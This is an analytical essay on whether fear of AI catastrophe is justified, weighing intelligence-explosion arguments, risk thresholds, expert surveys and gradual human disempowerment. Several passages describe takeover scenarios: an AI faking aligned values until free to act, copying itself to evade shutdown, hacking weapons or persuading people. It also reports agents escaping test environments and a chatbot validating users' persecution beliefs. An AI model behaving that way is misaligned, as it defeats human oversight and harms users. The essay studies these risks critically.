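A warning is stronger evidence the more likely it is to be given when the danger is real than when it is not. Suppose a person thinks there is a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, and then hears an expert's warning. If the expert had a 90 percent chance of giving it whether or not the danger was real, the estimate should stay at 1 percent. If the expert had a 90 percent chance of giving it when the danger was real and only a 30 percent chance otherwise, the odds triple and the estimate rises to about 3 percent. These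 figures are invented, but they show that an expert with a stake in the matter can still provide some evidence.

The fear is a panic if the public would have been afraid even without a real danger. Harper's history suggests that this often happens. He describes extinction panics that grew out of misread science in the early nineteenth century, and others that grew out of nuclear weapons. If people panic over both false and real dangers, the size of an alarm is weak evidence of how serious the danger is. September's alarm was partly a response to facts, because it came after real hacks, but the 150 million views add almost nothing to the evidence from the hacks themselves. This does not weaken the arguments that Good and Wiener made decades before the public was alarmed.

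A religious belief in the singularity would fail the test if its holders kept it whatever happened, and some of them may. Believers have often responded to a failed prophecy by choosing a new date, so a changed forecast is not enough to show that someone is following the evidence. A change made before the deadline is more reassuring. AI 2027 postponed its forecast of superintelligence to 2034 well before the end of 2027, while Hinton moved the danger closer as AI improved. Neither change proves that the forecasts are good, but both show a willingness to revise them. Readers who were persuaded only because the story felt familiar have more reason to doubt their belief.

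Company executives do worst on this test. If LaBossiere is right about what they gain, they could be expected to warn of extinction whether or not they had grounds for it, so their warnings alone should carry little weight. Their employees' warnings deserve more, especially from those who lose money by speaking, but a sincere belief may still not rest on evidence. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* assumes that the experts are sincere and asks what else could explain why so many of them believe in the danger. One possibility is selection: people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to take a job building it, so a laboratory's employees may have shared that conviction before they saw any evidence. Selection cannot explain Hawking's warning, because he was a physicist who worked on black holes rather than AI.

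Reassurance should get the same scrutiny, because companies need customers and regulators to trust their products. An executive would have a reason to say that AI is under control even if it were not.

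## When is it reasonable to fear an AI catastrophe?

A fear can have a suspicious origin and still be reasonable, so the danger itself needs examining. Anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to show that machines will become far more intelligent than people, that such machines would do terrible harm, and that nobody would stop them in time. Philosophers have argued for and against each of these claims. They have also asked how unlikely a catastrophe must be before people can safely ignore it.

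### Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) restates Good's argument as numbered premises so that opponents have to say which one they reject. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

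1. There will be AI before long, unless a defeater prevents it.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, unless a defeater prevents it.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, unless a defeater prevents it.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long, unless a defeater prevents it.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their ability to create other intelligent beings, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest.

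Chalmers supports the first premise by pointing out that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it faster. He measures intelligence by behaviour alone, which avoids some philosophers' objection that a machine could behave intelligently without having a mind. He does this because a machine that acts like a superintelligence would transform the world whether or not it was conscious. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but thought it more likely than not by 2100.

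The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the first human-level machine. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but parents cannot improve the process to produce geniuses. Engineers can usually improve a program or a learning algorithm, so Chalmers expects a human-level machine built that way to be followed by a more intelligent one.

The step to AI++ is the intelligence explosion. It depends on the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, which David Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. If each generation of machines is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, then after 49 generations the machines are more than 100 times as intelligent as the first designers. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5, the total improvement never exceeds about 21 percent.

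Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind to an intelligence explosion. He replies that small differences in design ability seem to have large effects. For example, Alan Turing helped invent the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. He adds that if machines also became much faster, a limited gain in intelligence could still have some of the effects of an explosion.

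Chalmers thinks an intelligence explosion is most likely to be prevented by a lack of motivation, because people or machines might choose not to build the next generation of AI. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the American government would not try to prevent AI that surpasses human intelligence, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first. Vinge had reached the same conclusion in 1993.

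The argument does not show that superintelligence would be harmful. Chalmers says it could cure all known diseases and end poverty, or end the human race.

### Would the growth continue?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but denies that anyone has given good reason to expect the long period of accelerating growth that would take them far beyond it. In one of Bostrom's models, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks claims of such unusual growth need extraordinary evidence. Researchers in 1960 similarly projected that the world's population would become infinite by 2026.

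Thorstad gives several reasons to expect a slowdown. One is that researchers make the easy discoveries first, so later ones cost more. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of pharmaceutical research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. Thorstad argues that cleverer researchers would not escape this problem, because the easy discoveries run out whether people or machines are looking for them.

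A single bottleneck can also limit the speed of a whole process. If engineers could make nine-tenths of a program's work instantaneous but could not speed up the rest, the program would run only ten times faster. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, which nobody can make thousands of times more efficient overnight. Chips are also approaching physical limits, since the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom.

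Finally, ability does not grow in proportion to computing power. Exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear improvements in chess ratings, weather forecasts and the prediction of protein shapes. The best chips of 2022 had about 33 million times as many transistors as those of 1972, but few people would say that computers had become that much more intelligent.

Thorstad finds Chalmers's Turing example unconvincing. It comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it is weak evidence that large gains would continue. Thorstad also argues that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers.

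This is a strong reply to the Turing example, but the wider case for a slowdown has weakened since 2024. Much of Thorstad's evidence comes from drugs, crops and computer chips, whereas Chan and colleagues' estimates come from AI research itself. Their central values point to accelerating progress, provided that no other bottleneck appears, so Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks holds up better. AI now writes a large share of Anthropic's code, but this does not show that successive generations of AI will keep bringing equally large improvements.

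### From superintelligence to catastrophe

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, the researcher Katja Grace (2022) sets out the rest of the case for catastrophe and what she sees as its gaps. As she describes it, the argument is that superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals, that those goals will probably be about as bad for people as an empty universe, and that enough such systems could take control of the future, either quickly or by gradually accumulating power and resources.

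Grace doubts that every system with a goal would try to control everything. A perfect maximiser would, because almost any resource might help it achieve its goal. But a household robot could tidy a home reliably by following a great many simple rules, without looking for new ways to make the world tidier. Another system might run a supermarket chain profitably without trying to manipulate everyone's brain, because it was not built to behave that way. Companies would also have reason to avoid extreme maximisers if such systems kept causing expensive problems.

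She also questions whether a small error in a machine's values would be disastrous. Yudkowsky had argued that leaving out a single value, such as the dislike of boredom, could ruin the future. Grace compares this to a child forgetting the nose when drawing a face. Programs trained on photographs almost never make that mistake, and a program trained on human choices might learn human values just as well. She accepts one important exception: a system might understand its situation and pretend to share its makers' values until it was free to act.

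In 2022, before companies sold AI agents on a large scale, Grace raised the hopeful possibility that most customers might want systems that transform text or images without trying to achieve anything in the world. That looks less likely now that agents carry out long tasks on their own and some have broken into real companies' systems. Her distinction between pursuing a goal and trying to control everything still matters, since an agent can hack a website to finish a task without trying to gain power over people.

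Thorstad adds that the danger is harder to establish without an intelligence explosion. If AI improves slowly, rival systems have time to appear and people have time to react, so a single machine is less likely to dominate the world. Less powerful machines would also be less able to destroy humanity. He notes growing agreement that even using every existing nuclear weapon to kill as many people as possible would probably fall far short of an existential catastrophe. This is a bigger problem for the fear of extinction than for the fear of takeover, because a system could gain lasting power without being able to kill everyone.

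### Could people stop it in time?

Some critics accept that AI could be dangerous but think ordinary precautions would be enough. Swoboda and colleagues, who also analysed the claim that talk of doomsday is a distraction, reconstruct two arguments of this kind from interviews and newspaper articles. They call one the Argument from Human Frailty. In outline, it runs:

1. AI can threaten humanity's existence only through human frailty, such as ignorance, carelessness or malice.
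2. People can therefore reduce the threat by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. They have good reasons to do that anyway.
4. Therefore, there is little need to spend significant resources on scenarios in which a superintelligence takes over.

OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face seems to support the argument, since Mitchell traced it to careless security.

But Swoboda and colleagues point out that people may need to study takeover scenarios to learn which frailties matter. An engineer who has never imagined a model trying to escape has less reason to check for it. They also doubt that frailty is always to blame. Several research groups could each work carefully and publish results that are dangerous only in combination. A defender of the frailty argument could call the lack of coordination a frailty too, but then every accident with any technology would count as a result of frailty, and the argument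 would give no guidance. Some frailties may also be impossible to remove, and with superintelligence people might get only one chance.

The Checkpoints for Intervention Argument is more optimistic about human control:

1. A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints. People would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the economy, give it access to terrible weapons and fail to switch it off.
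2. At each checkpoint, people would have an opportunity to intervene.
3. Therefore, people can prevent the catastrophe by making the right decisions.

The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer was "don't build one". Richards and his colleagues, who call AI's existential risk an "illusion", argue that a superintelligence would depend on people for electricity and chips, so it would have reason to keep them alive until machines could run the whole economy. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, suggested that if an AI tried to exterminate people, they would notice and turn the computers off. By 2023, however, he saw AI as an existential risk, mainly because people might misuse it.

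Swoboda and colleagues think the later checkpoints would probably fail. A superintelligence could earn money on financial markets, hack into weapons systems and persuade people to help it. It could also copy itself to other computers before anyone tried to switch it off. However, this reply assumes that the machine already has nearly every ability it needs. If Thorstad is right that progress will be slower, people could encounter weaker systems first and learn from their failures, and the later checkpoints could then offer more protection.

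They consider the decision whether to build a superintelligence the most promising checkpoint, but it works only if people recognise a dangerous system in advance and agree not to build it. New models have often shown abilities their makers did not predict. Competition also gives each company a reason to play down the danger, and no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause proposed in 2023. Anthropic's six-week delay in 2026 shows that a company can choose to stop briefly, but not that its competitors will stop too.

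### What do rogue-AI scenarios take for granted?

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, looked for hidden assumptions in the academic literature on existential risk from AI. In September 2024 they searched two large databases of scholarly journals and ended up with 81 peer-reviewed papers. At least two of the three researchers read each one.

Many of the papers treat humans and machines as competitors and measure machines' progress by results in games and tests. Bareis and colleagues object that success at a closed task is weak evidence of general ability. Many of the papers also assume that advanced AI will become conscious or self-aware, without explaining how more computing would produce awareness.

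Bareis and colleagues are particularly critical of calculated probabilities. One paper, for example, suggests that a certain kind of AI could reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe to about 0.05 percent. They argue that such figures make speculation look objective and turn a writer into an "expert" on the future. Other papers describe a sudden loss of control, which creates a sense that there is very little time to act.

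Their most striking finding concerns what is missing. Almost none of the papers discuss the chips, server farms, investment and politics on which AI development depends. Thorstad's paper, an earlier version of which was in the sample, is one of the few exceptions. Bareis and colleagues suggest that readers put a few questions to any scenario:

- Does the writer rely on consciousness or self-awareness to define the danger?
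- Does the writer treat results in games and tests as proof of general ability?
- Does the writer present the risk as something people can calculate?
- Who owns the infrastructure, and who could regulate it?
- Does the writer, or the writer's employer, gain from the attention?

These questions help identify weak scenarios, but some arguments hold up under several of them. Chalmers's argument does not require machines to be conscious, and Chan and colleagues discuss computing power and data at length. Bareis and colleagues also excluded books and blogs, where much of the debate takes place, and acknowledge that their sample does not cover every scientific view.

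They conclude that the scenarios are closer to "wishful worries", problems it would be nice to have instead of the real ones, than to plausible futures that policymakers should prioritise. That goes further than their evidence. A paper that leaves out the supply of chips has not shown that AI will escape control, but the omission is not evidence that a chip shortage will prevent it.

### "Big bang, low bar"

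People usually take precautions against a disaster long before anyone has proved it will happen. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) applies this to AI, partly in response to the *Nature* editorial against talk of doomsday. He argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before people can safely ignore it.

Emergency departments examine many people with chest pain who turn out to be healthy, because sending one heart attack patient home could be fatal. Criminal courts err in the other direction, letting some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. In both cases, the side whose mistake would do more harm has to meet a higher standard of proof. Price thinks the higher standard applies to people who dismiss the danger from AI, because wrongly ignoring it could kill eight billion people.

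Price uses commercial aviation as a familiar standard of safety. Airlines operate roughly 100,000 flights a day, so about three serious accidents a year would mean around one accident in 10 million flights. He suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from an AI that could wipe out humanity.

Multiplying a probability by the number of people at risk gives the expected number of deaths, an average that makes different risks comparable.

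| Chance that AI kills everyone | Expected deaths | Compared with the aviation standard |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 800 million | 1,000,000 times too high |
| 0.1 percent | 8 million | 10,000 times too high |
| One in 10 million | 800 | At the limit |

Someone who is 99.9 percent sure that AI will not kill everyone is therefore still far less confident than airline passengers can be about their flight. Price's principle is also compatible with Thorstad's scepticism. Thorstad is asking what people should believe, and he may be right that an intelligence explosion is improbable. It could still be too dangerous to ignore, which is the question Price is asking.

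The comparison has a weakness, however, because the aviation figure is a risk per flight and nobody has said what the equivalent of a flight is for AI. It could be a year, the release of a model or the whole transition to superintelligence. If companies released a hundred models, each with a one in 10 million chance of killing everyone, the total risk would be about one in 100,000.

**Pascal's mugging** is an objection to letting tiny probabilities govern decisions. In this thought experiment, a stranger demands your wallet and says he will otherwise use magic to kill a trillion people. Even if you think the chance that he can do it is only one in a billion, the expected number of deaths is 1,000. It seems you should hand over the wallet, and anyone could exploit you by naming a larger number. The same reasoning might forbid almost every new technology if somebody described a bad enough disaster.

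Price calls this a reasonable point. He replies that people should consider the expertise of whoever raises the alarm, which rules out the stranger, and that experts give probabilities for an AI disaster that are far from tiny. His reply works for someone who puts the chance at 5 percent, but it is less help to someone who puts it at one in a million, which is ten times the aviation limit but small enough for the mugging objection to apply again.

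Another objection is that the probabilities are invented. Price answers that people often have to act on rough estimates, as with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of one in 100,000, while engineers at the agency put it at about one in 100. There had been too few launches to calculate the risk from past failures. Engineers at the company that supplied the booster rockets warned that cold weather could make the seals fail, but their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. NASA had to decide whether to launch even though it lacked better statistics.

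Bareis and colleagues are right that a precise figure can disguise a guess, but that is not a reason to treat the risk as zero. A person can refuse to choose between 1 percent and 10 percent and still see that both are far above the aviation standard. However, the *Challenger* engineers had a weather forecast and knew of a weakness in a specific part. Nobody has evidence that specific about how a future superintelligence would fail.

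Price says least about the downsides of caution. He acknowledges that time and money are limited, and recommends that people working on present and future risks cooperate to avoid wasting either. But delay could also lead to deaths that AI would have prevented by curing diseases. Suppose a year's pause would reduce the chance of extinction from 0.1 percent to 0.05 percent, which would prevent four million expected deaths. If AI would have saved five million lives in that year, the pause would do more harm than good, at least for people alive today. These figures are invented, and counting future generations would favour the pause.

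Evidence that is enough to take a danger seriously may therefore not be enough to justify every response to it. The emergency department can accept many false alarms because an examination is a small burden, but it does not operate on everyone with chest pain. Supporters of a permanent worldwide ban on AI need a stronger case than supporters of safety tests and outside inspections, because a ban is closer to the operation and the tests and inspections are more like the examination.

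### What can a lay person conclude from divided experts?

Price's answer to the mugger relies on experts, but the experts disagree. In 2023, Grace and her colleagues ran one of the largest surveys of AI researchers, and 1,321 of them estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Kestin and Soares report a median answer of 5 percent and an average of 16.2 percent. At least half of the researchers therefore put the risk at 5 percent or less, while a minority with much higher estimates pulled up the average.

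Writers describe the same survey of researchers very differently. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which calls for a halt, refers to a "broad consensus" that misaligned AI poses a significant threat. It reports that 38 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) puts the share who saw at least that much danger at 37.8 to 51.4 percent, and calls the majority optimistic. Both descriptions are incomplete, because most researchers do not expect a catastrophe but many think the risk of one is higher than any airline passenger would accept on a flight.

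Estimates attributed to famous individuals are even less reliable. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists Hinton at 50 percent, while *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists him at 10 to 20 percent. The latter puts LeCun, the best-known sceptic, below 0.01 percent. That upper bound is 1,000 times the aviation limit, so by Price's standard LeCun could ignore the danger only if his actual estimate were much lower.

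AI models cannot settle the disagreement either. Researchers asked 241 models from 33 developers the 2023 question and got an answer of 10%, as reported in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). The models learned from text written by people, including these debates, so their answers are not an independent opinion.

These experts know how present systems work, but Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that this does not settle what hypothetical future ones will do. They ask whether AI will transform society at all, which comes before the question of whether it will be harmful. In their view, the answer depends on whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can usefully predict technology, and whether innovation will speed up or run into growing obstacles. None of these is purely a question of computer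 science. Even Hinton, who has described himself as "mildly depressed", has said that the difference between optimists and pessimists is one of temperament.

The historical record supports their caution. In 1909, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated trends in technology and thought and predicted that the curve of progress would become vertical by 2025 at the latest. Sceptics have made bad forecasts too. Theodore Modis, a critic of Kurzweil, argues that growth normally levels off, and in 2005 he expected internet use to settle at about 72 percent. In the United States it has since passed 90 percent.

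Fisher and Severini also find a weakness in surveys of experts. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013 and found that respondents expected superintelligence within 30 years of human-level AI. Only 31 percent of the people they approached replied, and about 68 percent of respondents came from conferences the pollsters had organised. People who already took the subject seriously were probably more likely to attend and to answer.

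This argument makes expert estimates less valuable but not worthless. AI researchers know more than most people about whether developers can predict and correct their systems' behaviour. The question is also less hypothetical than it was in January 2025, when Fisher and Severini wrote, because some agents have since escaped their test environments. And if nobody has the right expertise, people who confidently dismiss the danger have no better grounds than people who confidently predict a catastrophe.

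A lay person can estimate the risk without deciding which experts are right. Suppose she thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the sceptics are right and the risk is 0.01 percent, and a 10 percent chance that the worried experts are right and the risk is 10 percent. Her estimate should then be about 1 percent, nearly all of it due to the chance that the worried experts are right. To reach a much lower figure, she would have to be almost certain that they are wrong, and the disagreement among experts gives her little reason to be.

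It is reasonable for her to fear a 1 percent risk and to want companies and governments to reduce it. It would not be reasonable to treat extinction as the likely outcome, or to accept any remedy whatever its drawbacks. She should also adjust her fear to new evidence, worrying less if automated research runs into the bottlenecks Thorstad describes, and more if companies find that they cannot correct a powerful system and release it anyway.

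## Is the real danger that people give up their own agency?

Chalmers, Thorstad and Price all discuss machines that might become powerful enough to take control. Other philosophers think that people who fear AI have noticed something real but described it wrongly. In their view, people are already giving up control, so machines don't have to take it.

Imagine a manager who receives 400 applications whenever she advertises a job. In the first year, she has software rank them, but she still reads most of them and sometimes overrules the ranking. The rankings are usually sensible, so in the second year she reads only the top ten applications. She would have to explain herself if she hired a low-ranked applicant who did badly, but nobody would blame her for following the software. By the third year, she hires whoever the software ranks first. The software has never disobeyed her, but she no longer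 really decides whom to hire.

### Trusting machines too much

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett called this kind of handover insidious in *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?* (Edge, 2015), because "each step of it makes good local sense". He argued that it would be foolish to do long sums on paper when a calculator is faster and almost never wrong, or to navigate without GPS. If a diagnostic system proves more reliable than any doctor, he said, doctors will have a moral duty to use it, and one who defies it will risk a malpractice suit.

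Dennett saw nothing wrong with this as long as people understood the machines' limits and kept their own skills, but he thought both would be hard. People credit a useful machine with more understanding than it has, as they did with the early chatbot Eliza. They then ask it to do things it was not built for, and trust the results. They also lose the skills they no longer practise, so they are helpless if the machines stop working. He concluded that the real danger was "basically clueless" machines with authority "far beyond their competence". The manager would make this mistake if engineers had trained her software to predict which recruits would stay for two years, and she used its score to judge who would do the job well.

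Maden (2024), in *What Happens When Machines Become Smarter than People?*, quotes the remedies Dennett proposed in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*. Dennett argued that people should ridicule needless human touches in AI systems, such as chatty voices. He also argued that the law should make advertisers admit a system's shortcomings, as drug companies list side effects, and that people who deliberately hide those shortcomings should go to jail. These measures might reduce misplaced trust, but they would do little to preserve skills, because a manager who knows where her hiring software fails can still forget how to interview.

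### Machines that work without understanding

The philosopher Luciano Floridi, in *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L* (2015), rejects both sides of the debate about whether machines can think. The "Singularitarians" believe that superintelligence is likely in the foreseeable future, that it could well dominate humanity, and that people alive now must either prevent it or make sure it is benign. The "AItheists" believe that computers only manipulate symbols and can never think, so there is nothing to worry about.

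Floridi argues that machines can replace people without thinking, just as a dishwasher can replace someone at the sink. They succeed because people have "enveloped" the world in devices and data that suit the machines. In hiring, for example, employers use standard forms that software can read, and applicants fill them with the words they expect it to search for. A machine "no cleverer than a toaster" can then do work that once seemed to need insight, and people have to reconsider what is special about their own intelligence. Floridi sees the serious risk in Humanity At Large, or "H.A.L.", rather than in a computer like HAL in *2001*. The risk is that people will misuse such machines and harm much of humanity and the planet.

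His argument doesn't justify dismissing the fear of takeover. He calls apocalyptic visions of AI "just silly" because machines do not think. But a machine that can land an aircraft without understanding anything might also break into a power station's computers or evade its operators without understanding. Chalmers measured intelligence by behaviour for much the same reason. In *Should we be afraid of AI?* (2016), Floridi compares the future of AI to a dark room, in which people can either panic about monsters or turn on the light. Investigating instead of panicking is good advice, but the investigation could still reveal a real danger.

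### What people lose when they stop deciding

Nir Eisikovits, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts Boston, is more concerned with what happens to people who delegate their decisions. In Scientific American's *AI Is an Existential Threat—Just Not the Way You Think* (2023), he calls the danger "existential in the philosophical rather than apocalyptic sense". People who let algorithms decide who gets a job or a loan get less practice at judgement and become worse at it. Recommendation systems also leave less room for chance. A manager might once have interviewed an applicant with an odd career out of curiosity and found her best employee, but now she never sees that application. And if ChatGPT ends writing assignments, teachers will lose an important way of teaching critical thinking.

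People have always lost skills to technology, and few people with calculators miss doing long division. Judging job applicants is different because a manager who leaves it to software still needs that skill to notice when the software is wrong. If she loses it, she can no longer tell whether she should have handed over the decision.

The philosopher Shannon Vallor, in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024), thinks people may also forget what they are capable of. She cites Bengio, who calls an AI system superhuman if it "outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks", and OpenAI, which defines artificial general intelligence by its performance at economically valuable work. Neither definition requires a machine to feel, care or reflect on itself. Vallor points out that nobody calls a cheetah superhuman for outrunning people. She argues that calling a machine "superhuman"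 for its performance at tasks treats a human being as nothing more than a versatile machine for completing them. People may then see themselves as slow and inefficient machines, and stop valuing whatever has no market price.

Vallor put this objection to Bengio at a conference in September 2023, and he answered, "You don't think that your brain is a machine?" She was shocked to find that they disagreed more about human beings than about AI, though he later looked for common ground. However, Bengio's warning does not depend on the word "superhuman". An AI system that was better than people at hacking and persuasion could be dangerous even if it was worse than a child at everything Vallor values. Vallor agrees with Bengio that unpredictable AI in weapons and critical infrastructure is dangerous.

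In her book *The AI Mirror*, Vallor describes AI as a mirror of humanity's past. Comment's *Seeing AI Seeing Ourselves* quotes her argument that people acquire virtues by practising them, so automated reasoning can cause "moral deskilling" if it crowds out that practice. A manager who never has to weigh one applicant's claims against another's gets less practice at being fair. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *The AI Mirror* quotes her more hopeful conclusion that people have the power to resist this danger because they are its source. Vallor borrows an example from the philosopher Albert Borgmann, who saw people come to value cooking as a skill again after microwave ovens had made it unnecessary.

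### Free in principle

Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher at the University of Vienna who also co-wrote the study of "AI prophets", is concerned with how people form and change their beliefs. Coeckelbergh (2025), in *AI and Epistemic Agency*, discusses Claire, an imaginary white woman who grew up among racists and believes that white people are superior. She later learns that science does not support this. AI could make it harder for her to change her mind in three ways:

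- **Manipulation:** a propagandist uses AI to identify people like Claire and send them racist messages.
- **Bubbles:** personalised feeds show her mostly people who already agree with her.
- **Statistics by default:** an AI system tells her that skin colour and success are correlated in her society, and she takes this as support for her belief, although it does not show that one causes the other.

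Claire is still free in principle to change her mind, since nobody forbids it, but doing so becomes harder. The manager could have a similar problem. If her software gives low scores to people with career breaks because they have tended to leave sooner, she may come to believe that they are unreliable without asking why they left.

Coeckelbergh also worries about who gains the power that people give up. In *Europa moet niet proberen om Silicon Valley te kopiëren*, an interview for the Belgian magazine *Knack* (Hulstaert, 2026), he says that a few billionaires largely determine what the future looks like. He uses the deliberately provocative word "technofascism" for control that works through pleasure and convenience, so that people feel they are choosing freely. He admits that he too struggles to resist handing tasks to AI. According to Ahn's (2025) review of his book on AI and democracy,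 he warns that even well-meaning officials and designers may create systems that push human agency aside.

The claim that people are being controlled even when they feel free is hard to disprove. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest a clearer test. People routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the rules or take the decisions back. They are permanently disempowered only if they lose both meaningful influence and every realistic means of regaining it. The manager has only delegated if she can switch off the software next week and choose for herself. But her authority is mostly formal if the company has dismissed its recruiters and nobody left knows how to judge an applicant.

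### From lost agency to catastrophe

Eisikovits expects humanity to survive these losses in a diminished form. Others think gradual changes could end in catastrophe. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative existential risk. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence wiping out humanity in pursuit of some goal. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

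Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake content has made rational public debate almost impossible, and AI surveillance has spread through democracies as well as dictatorships. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, and people who no longer trust one another riot. Governments busy with crises at home fail to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

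Civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly Covid disrupted economies everywhere. But the world recovered, so Covid shows that a crisis can spread quickly, not that a collapse would be permanent. Even so, her argument weakens the usual division between existential risk and present harms. If disinformation and insecure software can contribute to a collapse, people who work to prevent them are also reducing existential risk.

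In Kasirzadeh's scenario, essential systems break down, whereas in the booming economy that Kulveit and colleagues describe, everything may seem to work well. Their argument for this "gradual disempowerment" has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they cannot function without human work and thought.
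3. If AI replaces that work and thought, people will have less influence over them.
4. Where there are already rewards for doing things that harm people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Problems in one area make others worse, as when rich companies use their money to shape laws.
6. If all of this goes far enough, people will no longer be able to command resources or influence events, and may not even be able to keep themselves alive.

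The most original idea, in the second step, is that AI could free states from needing their citizens. Even a dictator needs soldiers and police, who may refuse to fire on a crowd, but an automated force would remove that limit. Governments that live on oil revenue already depend less on their citizens, and taxes on AI could have the same effect. Even if the state supported everyone generously, its citizens would depend on a state that did not need them. In the worst case, AI businesses could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until food and housing became unaffordable, and people could die out without any machine attacking them.

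| | Decisive catastrophe | Accumulative catastrophe | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | A superintelligence with harmful goals | Many AI systems causing smaller harms | Companies, governments and individuals replacing people with AI |
| Why people cannot stop it | It happens too fast | Society can no longer absorb shocks | Institutions no longer depend on people |
| Outcome | Extinction or permanent ruin | Irreversible collapse | Permanent loss of influence, possibly extinction |
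| Proposed response | Central control, as with nuclear weapons | Monitoring across many sectors | Measuring and protecting human influence |

Competition makes the manager's problem harder, because her company may lose business if it insists on human recruiters. Kulveit and colleagues also expect people to stop developing skills before machines have fully replaced human workers, since few will spend years learning a job that may soon disappear. That would make the replacement harder to reverse.

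Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues both show society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. They describe feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that could slow it down, such as protest and political conflict. People still decide whether to use what technology makes possible. Jedlička thinks the expectation of superintelligence could cause a social upheaval before any superintelligence exists, much as a rumour can ruin a sound bank by making its customers withdraw their money.

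The events of 2026 give this objection some support. Residents stopped a data centre in Pennsylvania, and members of Congress drafted several bills after a single resignation alarmed the public. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but they expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. People can also organise against a building more easily than against thousands of managers who each use AI to save an hour a day. Jedlička shows that gradual disempowerment is not inevitable, but it could still be likely.

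### Are people becoming less capable?

More than a third of the chatbot users in Rainie and Anderson's survey said they were becoming too dependent on AI. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of dependence in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where Sharma then worked. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand had severe "disempowerment potential", though the rate was much higher when people discussed relationships or their way of life. In some conversations, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that others were persecuting them, or passed definite moral judgement on people it knew only from the user's account. In others, it wrote whole personal messages, which users apparently sent word for word.

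Such conversations became more common over time, and users rated them higher than other conversations. The ratings support Coeckelbergh's claim that people may welcome what weakens their agency. However, Sharma and colleagues measured the conversations' potential for harm and did not establish that users became less able to run their own lives. Two of the four authors had also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, so they were looking for a problem they already expected.

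The best evidence of lost skill comes from medicine, one of Dennett's own examples. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* of four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In examinations performed without AI, doctors found at least one such growth 28.4 percent of the time in the three months before the clinics introduced it, and 22.4 percent of the time in the three months afterwards. The drop is more worrying because the doctors were experienced. But the study compared different patients at different times, so something other than lost skill may explain part of the drop.

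AI can also prevent people from learning a skill. In a randomised experiment from January 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a test immediately afterwards, those who had used AI averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. Some participants who asked the assistant for explanations still did well, so how people use AI may matter as much as whether they use it.

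Both results fit Eisikovits's prediction, but detecting growths and learning a programming library are narrow skills that researchers can easily test. Judging character is harder to measure. Neither study followed people for years or showed that the losses are permanent. A doctor who practises without AI for a few months might recover the lost skill completely.

### Which arguments have aged?

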